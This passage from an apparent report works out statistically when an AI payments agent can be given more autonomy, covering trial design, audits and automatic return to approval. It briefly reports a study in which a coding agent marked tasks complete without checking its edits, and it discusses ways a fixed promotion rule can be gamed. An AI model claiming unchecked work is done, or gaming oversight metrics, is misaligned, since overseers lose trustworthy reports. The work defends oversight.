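*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Many proposals now use recent scores for this. Malik's network agents are promoted after meeting thresholds for a minimum period on several measures, including success rate and how often people override them, but the paper does not give the thresholds. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the evidence behind coding agents' claims, grants each level of autonomy when an agent's scorecard meets a target and withdraws it if, for example, a model upgrade makes the scores worse.

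The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) allows an agent that needs approval for every action to start acting alone, and notify people afterwards, once it has spent four weeks at that level with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted. The agent must also pass security tests and get sign-off from several managers. The payments agent handles 160 high-risk payments in four weeks, so it could have up to seven rejected and still meet the threshold. Even if the clerk caught every error, an agent with a 3% error rate would meet it 89% of the time. If the owner pooled all 3,200 payments, an agent could get 159 of the 160 high-risk ones wrong and still have an acceptance rate above 95%, provided it made no other errors.

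The framework's next step is stricter because it requires eight weeks with no critical incidents. If every wrong high-risk payment counts as a critical incident, an agent with a 1% error rate would have only a 4% chance of making 320 payments without one. But by the end of that period, the agent has already been paying suppliers without approval for eight weeks.

poojithamarreddy, in *Trust score architecture*, requires a trust score above 85% over 60 days, no constraint violations over 30 days, and a regression rate no worse than the human baseline. If the 30 days can begin at any time, the second condition is another clean run with restarts. For high-risk payments the run would be about 171 long, and an agent with a 1% error rate would complete one after about 11 weeks on average.

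The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* divides an agent's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size and measures the share that a person corrected in each. An agent qualifies for promotion when its latest correction rate is at or below a limit and lower than the rate three windows earlier. The paper doesn't specify the window size or the limit. A natural choice for the payments owner would be a window of one week's 40 high-risk payments and a limit of 1%. One correction in 40 is 2.5%, so only a week with no corrections meets the limit. The agent therefore qualifies in any week with no corrections that comes three weeks after a week with at least one.

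If the clerk corrects every error and nothing else, and errors are independent, agents would qualify at these rates:

| True error rate | Chance of qualifying within 14 weeks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 58% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 2% | 99% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 15% |

An agent with twice the tolerable error rate is almost certain to qualify, while an agent that never errs cannot, because its correction rate has no room to fall. The rule also requires a person to authorise the promotion, and a quality score where a validated one exists, but a manager who sees a clean week and a falling correction rate has little reason to refuse.

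Larger windows help only partly. With 299 payments in each window, the first comparison would come after 30 weeks, and an agent at the 1% limit would have about a 30% chance of qualifying at that point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against transferring authority on the basis of a small-sample percentage that has crossed a displayed threshold, and recommends a power analysis before any promotion.

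The owner could repair the rule with two changes. First, the agent would qualify if its correction rate had not risen, instead of only if it had fallen, so that a perfect record could pass. Second, the limit would apply to an upper bound that stays valid however many times the owner checks the results. That bound would be calculated from all the payments since the trial began, instead of the latest window, so a good week would add to the evidence without removing an earlier bad week from it.

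## When the required number of cases cannot be reached

No method of checking results can help an owner who has too few cases. Testing the 0.25% ceiling for very large transfers takes 1,197 clean transfers, and the payments agent makes only four a week, so the test would take almost six years. Engineers who build aircraft controls have faced a far worse version of this problem for decades.

### Why testing cannot confirm very low failure rates

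Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, which would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a test without failures would need about three times as many hours to support that rate.

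A requirement this strict can be reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Some complex products have also been extremely reliable, such as US telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand that a new product will do as well.

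Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system whose developers kept fixing faults. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, the ratio was 70. Testing finds the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

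They also worked out what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the next *t* hours will also be clean is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a clean record gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. Similarly, if every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the payments agent, with 299 clean payments, has an even chance of getting through the next 300 without an error.

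Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against their flight requirement would take 16 days. Replaying past payments is faster than waiting for new ones for the same reason. But somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, which may take much longer than running the test, and the company has only about 2,080 high-risk payments a year to replay.

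Safety engineers no longer dispute that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recognises this difficulty.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur turns this limit into a formula for tests of AI models. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given the number of cases the tester can afford. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of *p* and an acceptable one has a lower rate, *rp*. After *n* clean tests, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

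[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of this factor is about −*np*(1 − *r*). If the tester can afford at most *N* tests and wants the factor to fall to *τ* or lower, the smallest harm rate for which this is possible is about

*p*_min = −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With 100,000 tests, *r* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0014%, or about one harmful response in 72,000. If the rate is lower than that, even 100,000 clean tests cannot double the odds that the model is the safer of the two.

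The payments owner can do the same calculation for a year's work, comparing an error rate with half that rate. A run of 2,080 clean payments shifts the odds tenfold toward the lower rate only if the higher rate is at least 0.22%. For the year's 208 very large transfers, the higher rate would have to be at least 2.2%, nearly nine times the ceiling for that class.

Kaur derives *τ* from the consequences of a mistake. If deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe were *O* before the test, then *τ* = 1/(*LO*). For a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, *τ* is 0.01. The regulator then needs 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

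The boundary depends on these choices and is not a fixed property of the model. It would be half as high if the acceptable model never did harm (*r* = 0). A clean result below the boundary still supports an upper bound, though that bound may be too high to be useful.

When there are too few cases, a more revealing test can provide stronger evidence from a single trial. Suppose a team of experts forges invoices and would get one past an unsafe agent 90% of the time and past a safe agent 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean results on ordinary test prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would also get an invoice past a safe agent 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The owner therefore has to estimate both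 success rates by trying the team on an agent known to be unsafe and on one known to be safe. A hundred attempts in which the team learns from each failure count as one trial, since they are not independent.

### Driverless cars

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports RAND's answer as 275 million miles without a death. GlobalSpec describes RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would have needed about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

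If some deaths occur, the distances become much longer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take that fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 5 billion miles, but at that distance a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass only about half the time. Raising that chance, known as the test's power, to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

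Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, now drives far more miles than RAND's hypothetical fleet. Its published mileage for five areas totals about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). These figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 78 airbag crashes where they would have had 435.

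The table adds one-sided 95% bounds calculated from those counts, on the assumption that the human figures are exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that changes speed by under 1 mph | no reliable figure | 45% of reported crashes in an earlier edition | no comparison |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | at least 78% fewer |
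| Crash with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | at least 87% fewer |
| Death alone | about 3 at the 2013 national rate | counted with serious injuries | unresolved |

For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo (2026) gives a reduction of 82% over the 220 million miles to the end of March.

The record is therefore strongest for crashes of moderate severity. Waymo says it cannot yet estimate with confidence how often human drivers have the slightest contacts, so there is no reliable rate for comparison, and driving more miles would not supply one. For deaths, there are still too few miles. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. If all three were fatal, the observed death rate would be about the same as the human rate.

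A big reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but it is not a measurement of deaths. If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that Waymo's rate is lower. At its reported pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that mileage in about a year and a half. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take more than 40 years if the rate equals the human one, and longer if it is lower.

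### Disputes over the human comparison

The choice of human drivers for comparison affects these results as much as the mileage does. Waymo uses crash rates for surface streets, which suit its city driving better than a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a snow-covered country road, though the objection does not weaken the comparison on the mapped urban roads.

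The average driver may also be too easy a standard. RAND cites an estimate that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes and lists speeding, distraction and fatigue among them, so a careful driver would presumably crash less than the average. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over Waymo's mileage, and the record would still support a reduction of at least 73%. The human figure would have to be about seven times too high before the serious-crash result stopped favouring Waymo, and between four and five times too high for the airbag result. A different benchmark could therefore change the size of these reductions but is unlikely to reverse them.

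Combining cities raises a different problem, which is that the overall result may not hold in each city. Atlanta contributed 8.6 million of the 271 million miles. At the average rate, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, so the absence of serious crashes in Atlanta alone would prove almost nothing. Applying the overall result to Atlanta assumes that the cars perform about as well there as in Phoenix.

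A count of miles can also miss rare sequences of events. In August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. No practical mileage requirement would have produced enough crashes like this to measure how the car behaves after them. Cruise would have had to stage them on a test track or in simulation.

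### Adding what the owner already knows

An owner usually knows something about an agent before the trial, such as how similar agents performed. Bayesian methods use a prior to combine that knowledge with the count.

Few people could justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. When a trial finds few or no errors, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the owner to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is no higher than some goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the agent.

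Suppose the payments owner is 90% confident, before the trial, that the agent's error rate is at most 0.2%. After a clean trial, the least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 0.2% and the other 10% just above the 1% ceiling, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. The calculation has four steps:

1. The odds that the agent is good start at 0.90/0.10 = 9.
2. For 95% confidence, they must reach 0.95/0.05 = 19.
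3. The trial therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9 = 2.11.
4. Each clean payment multiplies them by 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081, so the owner needs ln 2.11 / ln 1.0081, or 93 clean payments.

That is a little over two weeks' work, compared with seven and a half weeks for the 299 payments the standard method requires. The next table shows what happens if the owner starts with a different belief.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean payments needed if the goal is 0.2% | If the goal is 0.5% |
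|---|---|---|
| 10% | 639 | 1,021 |
| 50% | 366 | 585 |
| 80% | 194 | 310 |
| 90% | 93 | 149 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An owner who is already 95% confident needs no trial, while a sceptic needs more than twice as many payments as the standard method requires. Prior confidence matters in the same way for cars. RAND calculates that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate 69 million for someone who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer, and 476 million for someone who is 10% confident. Their method never supports a death rate below the goal, however many miles the car drives without a death, because the stated belief does not cover lower rates.

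After an error, the method requires many more cases. Suppose the owner thinks that an agent's error rate could be as low as one in 100,000. Under the least favourable prior, a good agent then almost never errs, so a single error is strong evidence that the agent is bad. The owner who needed 93 clean payments would need 764 payments with one error, compared with 473 under the standard method. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation.

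### How far to trust the prior

The smaller sample is enough only if the prior is right. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 39% chance of making 93 payments without an error, compared with a 5% chance of making 299 without one. The method can still work if few such agents take the test. If 90% of the agents that companies test have an error rate of 0.2% and the rest have a rate of 1%, only 5% of those that pass will have the higher rate, as the method is meant to ensure. But if only half have the lower rate, about 32% of those that pass will have the higher one.

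Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods but doubt that anyone can usually justify a strong prior for complex software. If a developer's first *n* products all met a standard and nothing else is known, they estimate the chance that the next one will meet it as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This chance reaches 90% after eight successes out of eight. For the payments agent, someone would need to have shown that eight similar agents each had an error rate of at most 0.2%, which takes 1,497 payments without an error per agent at 95% confidence. The short trial of 93 payments would then depend on about 12,000 payments made elsewhere, by agents that might not resemble this one.

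Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of confidence is a simple safety system that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even when the AI makes a mistake. For example, a payments company could install ordinary software that blocks any transfer to bank details that staff have not verified. Engineers can test such a rule far more completely than a language model. This would justify strong confidence that the agent cannot send money to unverified bank details, but not that it will pay suppliers the right amount.

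A prior that is the worst case for one question may be too optimistic for another. In the payments example, suppose the owner has seen only ten clean payments and wants to forecast losses. The prior used above gives an expected error rate of 0.27%, but another prior that fits the same belief gives 0.57%, because it allows a bad agent's error rate to be much higher than 1%.

The records may also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. The paper shows that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. A payments log should likewise record whether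 each failure was a genuine invoice refused or a forged one paid.

The critics have the stronger case when the prior rests on a supplier's reputation or a manager's impression, but the defenders do when it comes from counted cases or a mechanism that someone has checked, because ignoring good evidence also has drawbacks. Either way, the owner should fix the prior before the trial and report how many payments a sceptic would have required. The 93 payments would also be too few to cover a quarter-end.

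### What remains possible with too few cases

For the very large transfers, the owner could wait almost six years, but there are quicker options.

One option is to claim less. After a year with no errors in 208 transfers, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%, which allows for up to three wrong transfers a year. The owner can truthfully report that figure instead of calling the agent safe.

Reducing the harm from each error makes a higher error rate tolerable. Suppose a wrong transfer in this class loses $200,000 on average. At the 0.25% ceiling, the company would lose about $104,000 a year. To stay within that amount at an error rate of 1.4%, it would have to limit the loss per error to about $35,000. It could send the first $35,000 of each transfer and release the rest once the supplier confirms, through a phone number already on file, that the money arrived. The owner can enforce this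 cap but can only estimate the error rate. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend the same general approach for aircraft, which is to design the system so that its safety does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure.

The company could also make transfers reversible by holding each one for two days before the money leaves. Someone or something would have to check for errors during those two days. With an upper bound of 1.4%, the check would have to stop about 83% of wrong transfers to bring the rate of actual losses down to 0.25%. The check and the agent may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because a case that is hard for one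 version tends to be hard for the others. The owner should therefore measure the check's catch rate on errors that the agent actually made.

Pooling evidence from several companies would shorten the wait. If ten companies used the same version of the agent, and each made four very large transfers a week, they would reach 1,197 transfers in 30 weeks. The companies would need to define an error the same way and make similar payments. Zhao and colleagues show how much extra evidence a doubt about similarity can require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor has no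 separate belief about how safe the car is in the second city. A company that joins such a pool should therefore still collect some cases of its own.

The owner can also limit how much the agent does alone until more evidence arrives. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys cars in stages and each safe stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. RAND similarly called for regulations that evolve with the technology. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, an agent with 208 clean transfers has about a 9% chance of making at least one error in the next 20, but about a 50% chance in the next 208. The owner could allow 20 more transfers and then decide again. Whether a 9% chance is acceptable depends on how much money the owner could lose to a wrong transfer.

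The remaining option is to keep the clerk's approval for very large transfers. At $12.50 a transfer, approval costs $2,600 a year. If the agent's error rate were 1% and the clerk caught 80% of the errors, approval would prevent about $333,000 in losses a year. Even at 0.1%, it would prevent about $33,000. Approval costs so little compared with a single loss that the owner has little reason to seek the missing evidence. Such evidence is much more valuable in work like driving, where nobody can approve each action in time.

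## Writing the rule for expanding autonomy

If clerks keep approving the very large transfers, the agent might one day make the remaining 36 high-risk payments a week alone. The owner can now write the expansion rule for those payments. This one-page rule, written before the trial, states which results will allow, delay or reverse wider autonomy.

### The plan for the payments agent

| Item | Entry |
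|---|---|
| Scope | 36 high-risk payments a week. Clerks keep approving very large transfers, and all high-risk payments in the four weeks around the year-end. |
| Version | One model, prompt and set of tools, frozen from 1 February 2027. Any change ends the count. |
| Error | A wrong supplier, wrong amount, duplicate payment or split that evades a check, scored on the agent's first proposal. A payment that nobody can verify counts as an error. |
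| High-risk criteria | Above a set amount, first payment to a supplier, or bank details changed in the past month. Software applies the label on arrival. |
| Tolerable rate | 1%, which is 0.8 points above the 0.2% of a clearly good agent |
| Detectable effect | 0.42 points above 0.2%, with 80% power |
| Sample | 432 to 720 payments |
| Window | 12 to 20 weeks of intake, then 60 days of follow-up, with suppliers confirming what they received |
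| Looks | 24 June (432 payments), 22 July (576) and 19 August (720) |
| Reviewers | A clerk approves each payment. An auditor who has not seen the clerk's decision scores it, and a second auditor confirms any error. |
| Amendments | Only the head of internal audit, in writing, before seeing any result that the change could affect |

If intake starts on 1 February, it will include the 31 March quarter-end before the first look. If fewer payments arrive than expected, the first look is delayed until the count is complete.

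The auditors must also catch at least 40 of 50 planted errors before the first look. If they catch 80% of real errors at once, and half of the remainder surface every 30 days, about 98% will have surfaced by the first decision. An agent with a true error rate of 1% then has about a 4% chance of passing at any of the three looks. An agent with a rate of 0.2% fails about 19% of the time, just under the 20% the owner accepted earlier. An agent with a rate of 0.62% fails 80% of the time, so the detectable effect is 0.42 percentage points, the difference between 0.62% and 0.2%.

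### Three possible results

| Result | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expand by one step | No errors in 432 payments, at most one in 576, or at most two in 720, and at least 40 planted errors caught | One error, at payment 205 |
| Continue unchanged | Too many errors for the current look, or a third error at any time | Errors at payments 120, 310 and 610 |
| Withdraw | Two errors within 100 payments of each other, at any time | Errors at payments 61 and 148 |

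In the first example, the record on 24 June shows one error in 432 payments. The plan allows no errors at that look, so the clerk keeps approving payments. On 22 July, the record shows one error in 576 payments, which the plan allows, so the agent moves up one step.

The second example is the most likely to cause an argument, because the agent fails with an observed error rate of 0.49%, half the tolerable rate. A manager who wanted to expand its autonomy would certainly point this out. The trial ends in week 17, when the third error means the agent can no longer pass. The upper confidence bound is about 1.3%, so the record does not rule out a rate above the limit. The clerk keeps approving, and this version doesn't get a second trial.

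In the third example, the second error comes in week five. The agent stops preparing high-risk payments that day, and clerks prepare them until someone finds the cause. Two errors in 148 payments are weak evidence, since an agent exactly at the 1% limit would make at least that many 44% of the time, but they are enough here because withdrawing autonomy requires less evidence than expanding it.

### Why the detectable effect comes first

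Suppose the owner had written no plan and let the agent make 108 payments alone, and it made one error. Its error rate under approval was 0.2%, and at that rate 108 payments would include at least one error 19% of the time. The owner would therefore find no significant difference and report that removing approval had no effect.

Only two or more errors would have been significant. If the agent's error rate had risen to 1%, the experiment would have had a 71% chance of missing it. For 80% power the rate would have to reach about 2.75%, so the MDE is about 2.5 points, three times the tolerable increase of 0.8 points. When the MDE exceeds the tolerable increase, a finding of "no difference" does not justify expanding autonomy, because the trial would probably have produced the same finding if the agent had become unacceptable. Even an MDE equal to the tolerable increase is too large for this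 owner, since it leaves a 20% chance of missing that increase, so the plan's MDE is about half the tolerable increase.

If the owner has to write down the MDE before the experiment, they will see that 108 payments are too few to answer the question. Otherwise, they can wait until they know there was one error and then decide that only a rise of three points would have mattered.

The other entries in the plan rule out similar excuses. The owner of the agent with three errors could call one a near miss because the supplier returned the duplicate payment, and exclude another by dropping the quarter-end week as untypical. If all three errors involved new suppliers, the owner could claim a perfect record with established ones. Each of these arguments might be reasonable, which makes them hard to resist once the result is known. If the owner excused one error at each look, an agent with a 1% error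 rate would have about a 13% chance of passing, up from about 4%.

### Evidence that declaring outcomes changes results

Medical researchers have tried declaring outcomes in advance on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Before publishing, researchers had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones in a public database, which meant declaring the main outcome in advance.

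Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one, and the two successful trials were not among those 12, 56% of the later trials would have been positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

That is suggestive, but registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. They rule out some explanations fairly well. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), and industry sponsorship, which should favour positive results, was very common after 2000. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because it leaves a new drug less to improve. In Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency"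 Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*, David Gordon of the institute said that the early trials may have been "the proverbial low-hanging fruit", and the psychologist Brian Nosek suggested checking whether the early positive results had held up in later research. If most of them had, Gordon's explanation would be more plausible.

The effect is much smaller when registered and unregistered trials from the same years are compared, which removes differences due to date. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little evidence of any difference in positive findings, even after separating trials by when they registered. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found that 67% of trials registered in advance were positive, compared with 73% of the others,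 a gap that could be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* also found no significant difference between registered and unregistered acupuncture trials.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared the size of the benefits that trials reported. Trials registered late or not at all tended to report larger benefits than those registered in advance. Their odds ratio, a measure of treatment effect where lower values meant more benefit, was 0.81 times that of trials registered in advance (95% interval 0.65 to 1.02), which narrowly missed statistical significance. Dechartres and colleagues chose not to add more trials after seeing this result, because they would have been basing that decision on it.

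The effect is weak partly because many trials are registered too late to constrain the researchers. In the sample that Dechartres and colleagues used, only a third of registered trials were registered before or within a month of starting, and 54 of 225 were registered after the data for their main outcome had been collected. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found late registration in 20% of registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals from 2017 to 2021.

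A detailed analysis plan seems to matter more than registration itself. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. The published version, by Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), adds that registrations often contain too little detail to limit what researchers do with their data.

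The largest gap comes from psychology, where some journals review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data, a format called Registered Reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias, fewer false positives or both a plausible cause.

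This evidence suggests that the payments owner would do better with a detailed plan that somebody else enforces. A dated memo promising to "monitor accuracy" would probably achieve nothing. The head of internal audit should therefore approve the plan before 1 February, keep the signed copy, compare the final report with it line by line, and circulate the result even if the agent fails.

### From supervised to unsupervised work

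In the trial, a clerk checks every payment before it is sent. Scoring the agent's first proposal keeps the clerk's corrections out of the count, but it does not show what the agent would do without a clerk.

The clerk who approves payments stops one error from causing others. Suppose that once in every 500 payments, the agent saves a wrong account number for a supplier. The clerk corrects the number the first time it is used, so the error rate is 0.2%. Without the clerk, the agent pays the wrong account six times before the supplier complains. The error rate is then 1.2%, although the agent saves wrong numbers no more often than before.

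People also adjust to the approval step. A department may send incomplete invoices when it knows a clerk will review them, or may check its invoices more carefully once it knows the review has ended. The agent may pass fewer doubtful cases to a person if its instructions no longer mention one. Some of these changes would raise the error rate and others would lower it, and the supervised record cannot show which effect will be larger.

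*Soei* gives an idea of how much unnoticed work a supervisor may be doing. It analysed 45 coding sessions by one developer, who was there to check what the agent handed back. In an estimated 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, the logs show no check of any kind after the last edit. Of the tasks the agent marked as complete after editing, 58% had no check between the edit and that claim. An unchecked edit is not necessarily wrong, and the developer may have tested some of the code outside the logs. But any errors in those edits were left for the developer to find, and without a developer they would have gone into use.

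The only direct evidence about unsupervised work comes from letting the agent do some. The plan therefore expands autonomy in small steps:

| Step | Payments the agent sends alone | Audits | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random quarter (9 a week) | All, within two days | 12 weeks (108 payments) |
| 2 | A random three-quarters (27 a week) | All, within two days | 12 weeks (324 payments) |
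| 3 | All 36 | A random 9 a week | No end |

After 108 unsupervised payments with no errors, the upper bound on the unsupervised error rate is still 2.7%. Steps 1 and 2 together provide 432 payments, the number needed for the first look of the original trial. The supervised record qualifies the agent only for step 1. The agent reaches step 3 only when its unsupervised payments alone meet the same limits on errors, again after 60 days of follow-up.

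Small steps help most with errors that the auditors miss. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its unsupervised payments wrong and nobody notices for 60 days. It would make about 15 wrong payments in that time if it sent all 36 payments a week unsupervised, and about four if it sent nine.

### Random audits and automatic return

At step 3 the auditors check only a quarter of the payments. Software should pick them at random after the agent has sent them, so that neither the agent nor the staff can take special care with the ones that somebody will check. If the true error rate is *p*, auditors catch a share *c* of the errors they look at, and they check *n* payments, the chance that they find at least one error is

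1 − (1 − *c* × *p*)^*n*.

With *c* at 80%, nine audits a week give these chances:

| True error rate | Within 4 weeks (36 audits) | Within 13 weeks (117 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 17% |
| 1% | 25% | 61% |
| 3% | 58% | 94% |
| 5% | 77% | 99% |

The owner can also solve the formula for *n*. A 90% chance of catching a rise to 3% takes ln 0.1 / ln 0.976, or 95 audits, about 11 weeks of auditing. On average, the agent would make about five wrong payments before the auditors caught one. If that is too many, the auditors need to check a larger share of payments.

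If the sample contains one error, the auditors should check the other 108 payments from the past four weeks. The error should not by itself end the agent's autonomy, because one would turn up in about a sixth of all quarters even with a good agent. The auditors have a 93% chance of finding another error among the 108 payments if the error rate is 3%, and a 16% chance if it is 0.2%.

The trial's withdrawal rule also works for reinstating the clerk's approval. If the agent makes two errors within 100 unsupervised payments, the clerk must again approve all high-risk payments. If every payment is audited, an agent with a 5% error rate would trigger this after about 40 payments on average, one with a 1% rate after about 260, and one with a 0.2% rate after about 3,260. Agents with a 0.2% rate would therefore be returned to approval by mistake about once in every 90 weeks of full work, which is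 tolerable.

The return has to happen in the payment software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, in which a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead, from an effective gate, in which the decision changes what the system can do next. An email telling the owner that the agent has crossed the threshold would be advisory, and the owner might not see it in time.

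When an agent is returned to a lower level of autonomy, someone has to find out why its measured quality fell. *The Digital Apprentice* separates three causes: the people directing the agent have changed how they work, the agent has become worse, or the scoring criteria have shifted. For instance, a new company rule on confirming bank details could make an unchanged agent look careless. Under that framework, the agent must meet all the conditions for promotion again, whatever the cause.

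### Objections to a fixed rule

Anyone who knows the rule can try to satisfy it without making the agent safer. Staff could steer difficult invoices to the clerk, label fewer payments as high-risk, or adjust the agent's prompt until it does well on whatever the auditors notice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates the last problem with a score that keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked. The plan offers some protection because software applies the high-risk label and suppliers provide a check that does not depend on the auditors. The auditors can also investigate if the number of high-risk payments falls well below 36 a week or the agent starts passing more of them to clerks. A determined owner could still get round these protections, but without a fixed rule the owner would only need to interpret the record favourably.

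A stronger objection is that the plan rejects agents that are good enough. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerable rate, passes only about a third of the time. Whether this matters depends on what approval costs, which is about $23,400 a year for 36 payments a week. If a wrong payment in this group loses $20,000 on average, a clerk who catches 80% of errors prevents losses of about $150,000 a year at an error rate of 0.5%, and about $60,000 at 0.2%. Refusing these agents therefore saves the company money. Expansion would make sense only if faster payment were worth more than the difference, which is about $36,500 a year for the better agent, before paying for any audits. The owner should settle that before planning a trial, since passing the trial permits expansion without showing that it is worthwhile. Where approval delays urgent help, the calculation could easily favor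 expansion.

The hardest objection to answer is that models change faster than the plan can test them. Even if the agent makes no errors, it cannot reach step 3 before February 2028, a year after the trial begins, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then. The owner can save some time by replaying past payments through both versions and, if the results agree closely enough, starting the new one at step 1 instead of under full approval. A company that installs every new model as soon as it appears will still never get past the early steps. That is a real drawback, but without the rule the company would still lack evidence about the new model. It would do better to invest in controls outside the model, such as the block on unverified bank details, because tests of those controls remain valid when the model changes.

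## Judging Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

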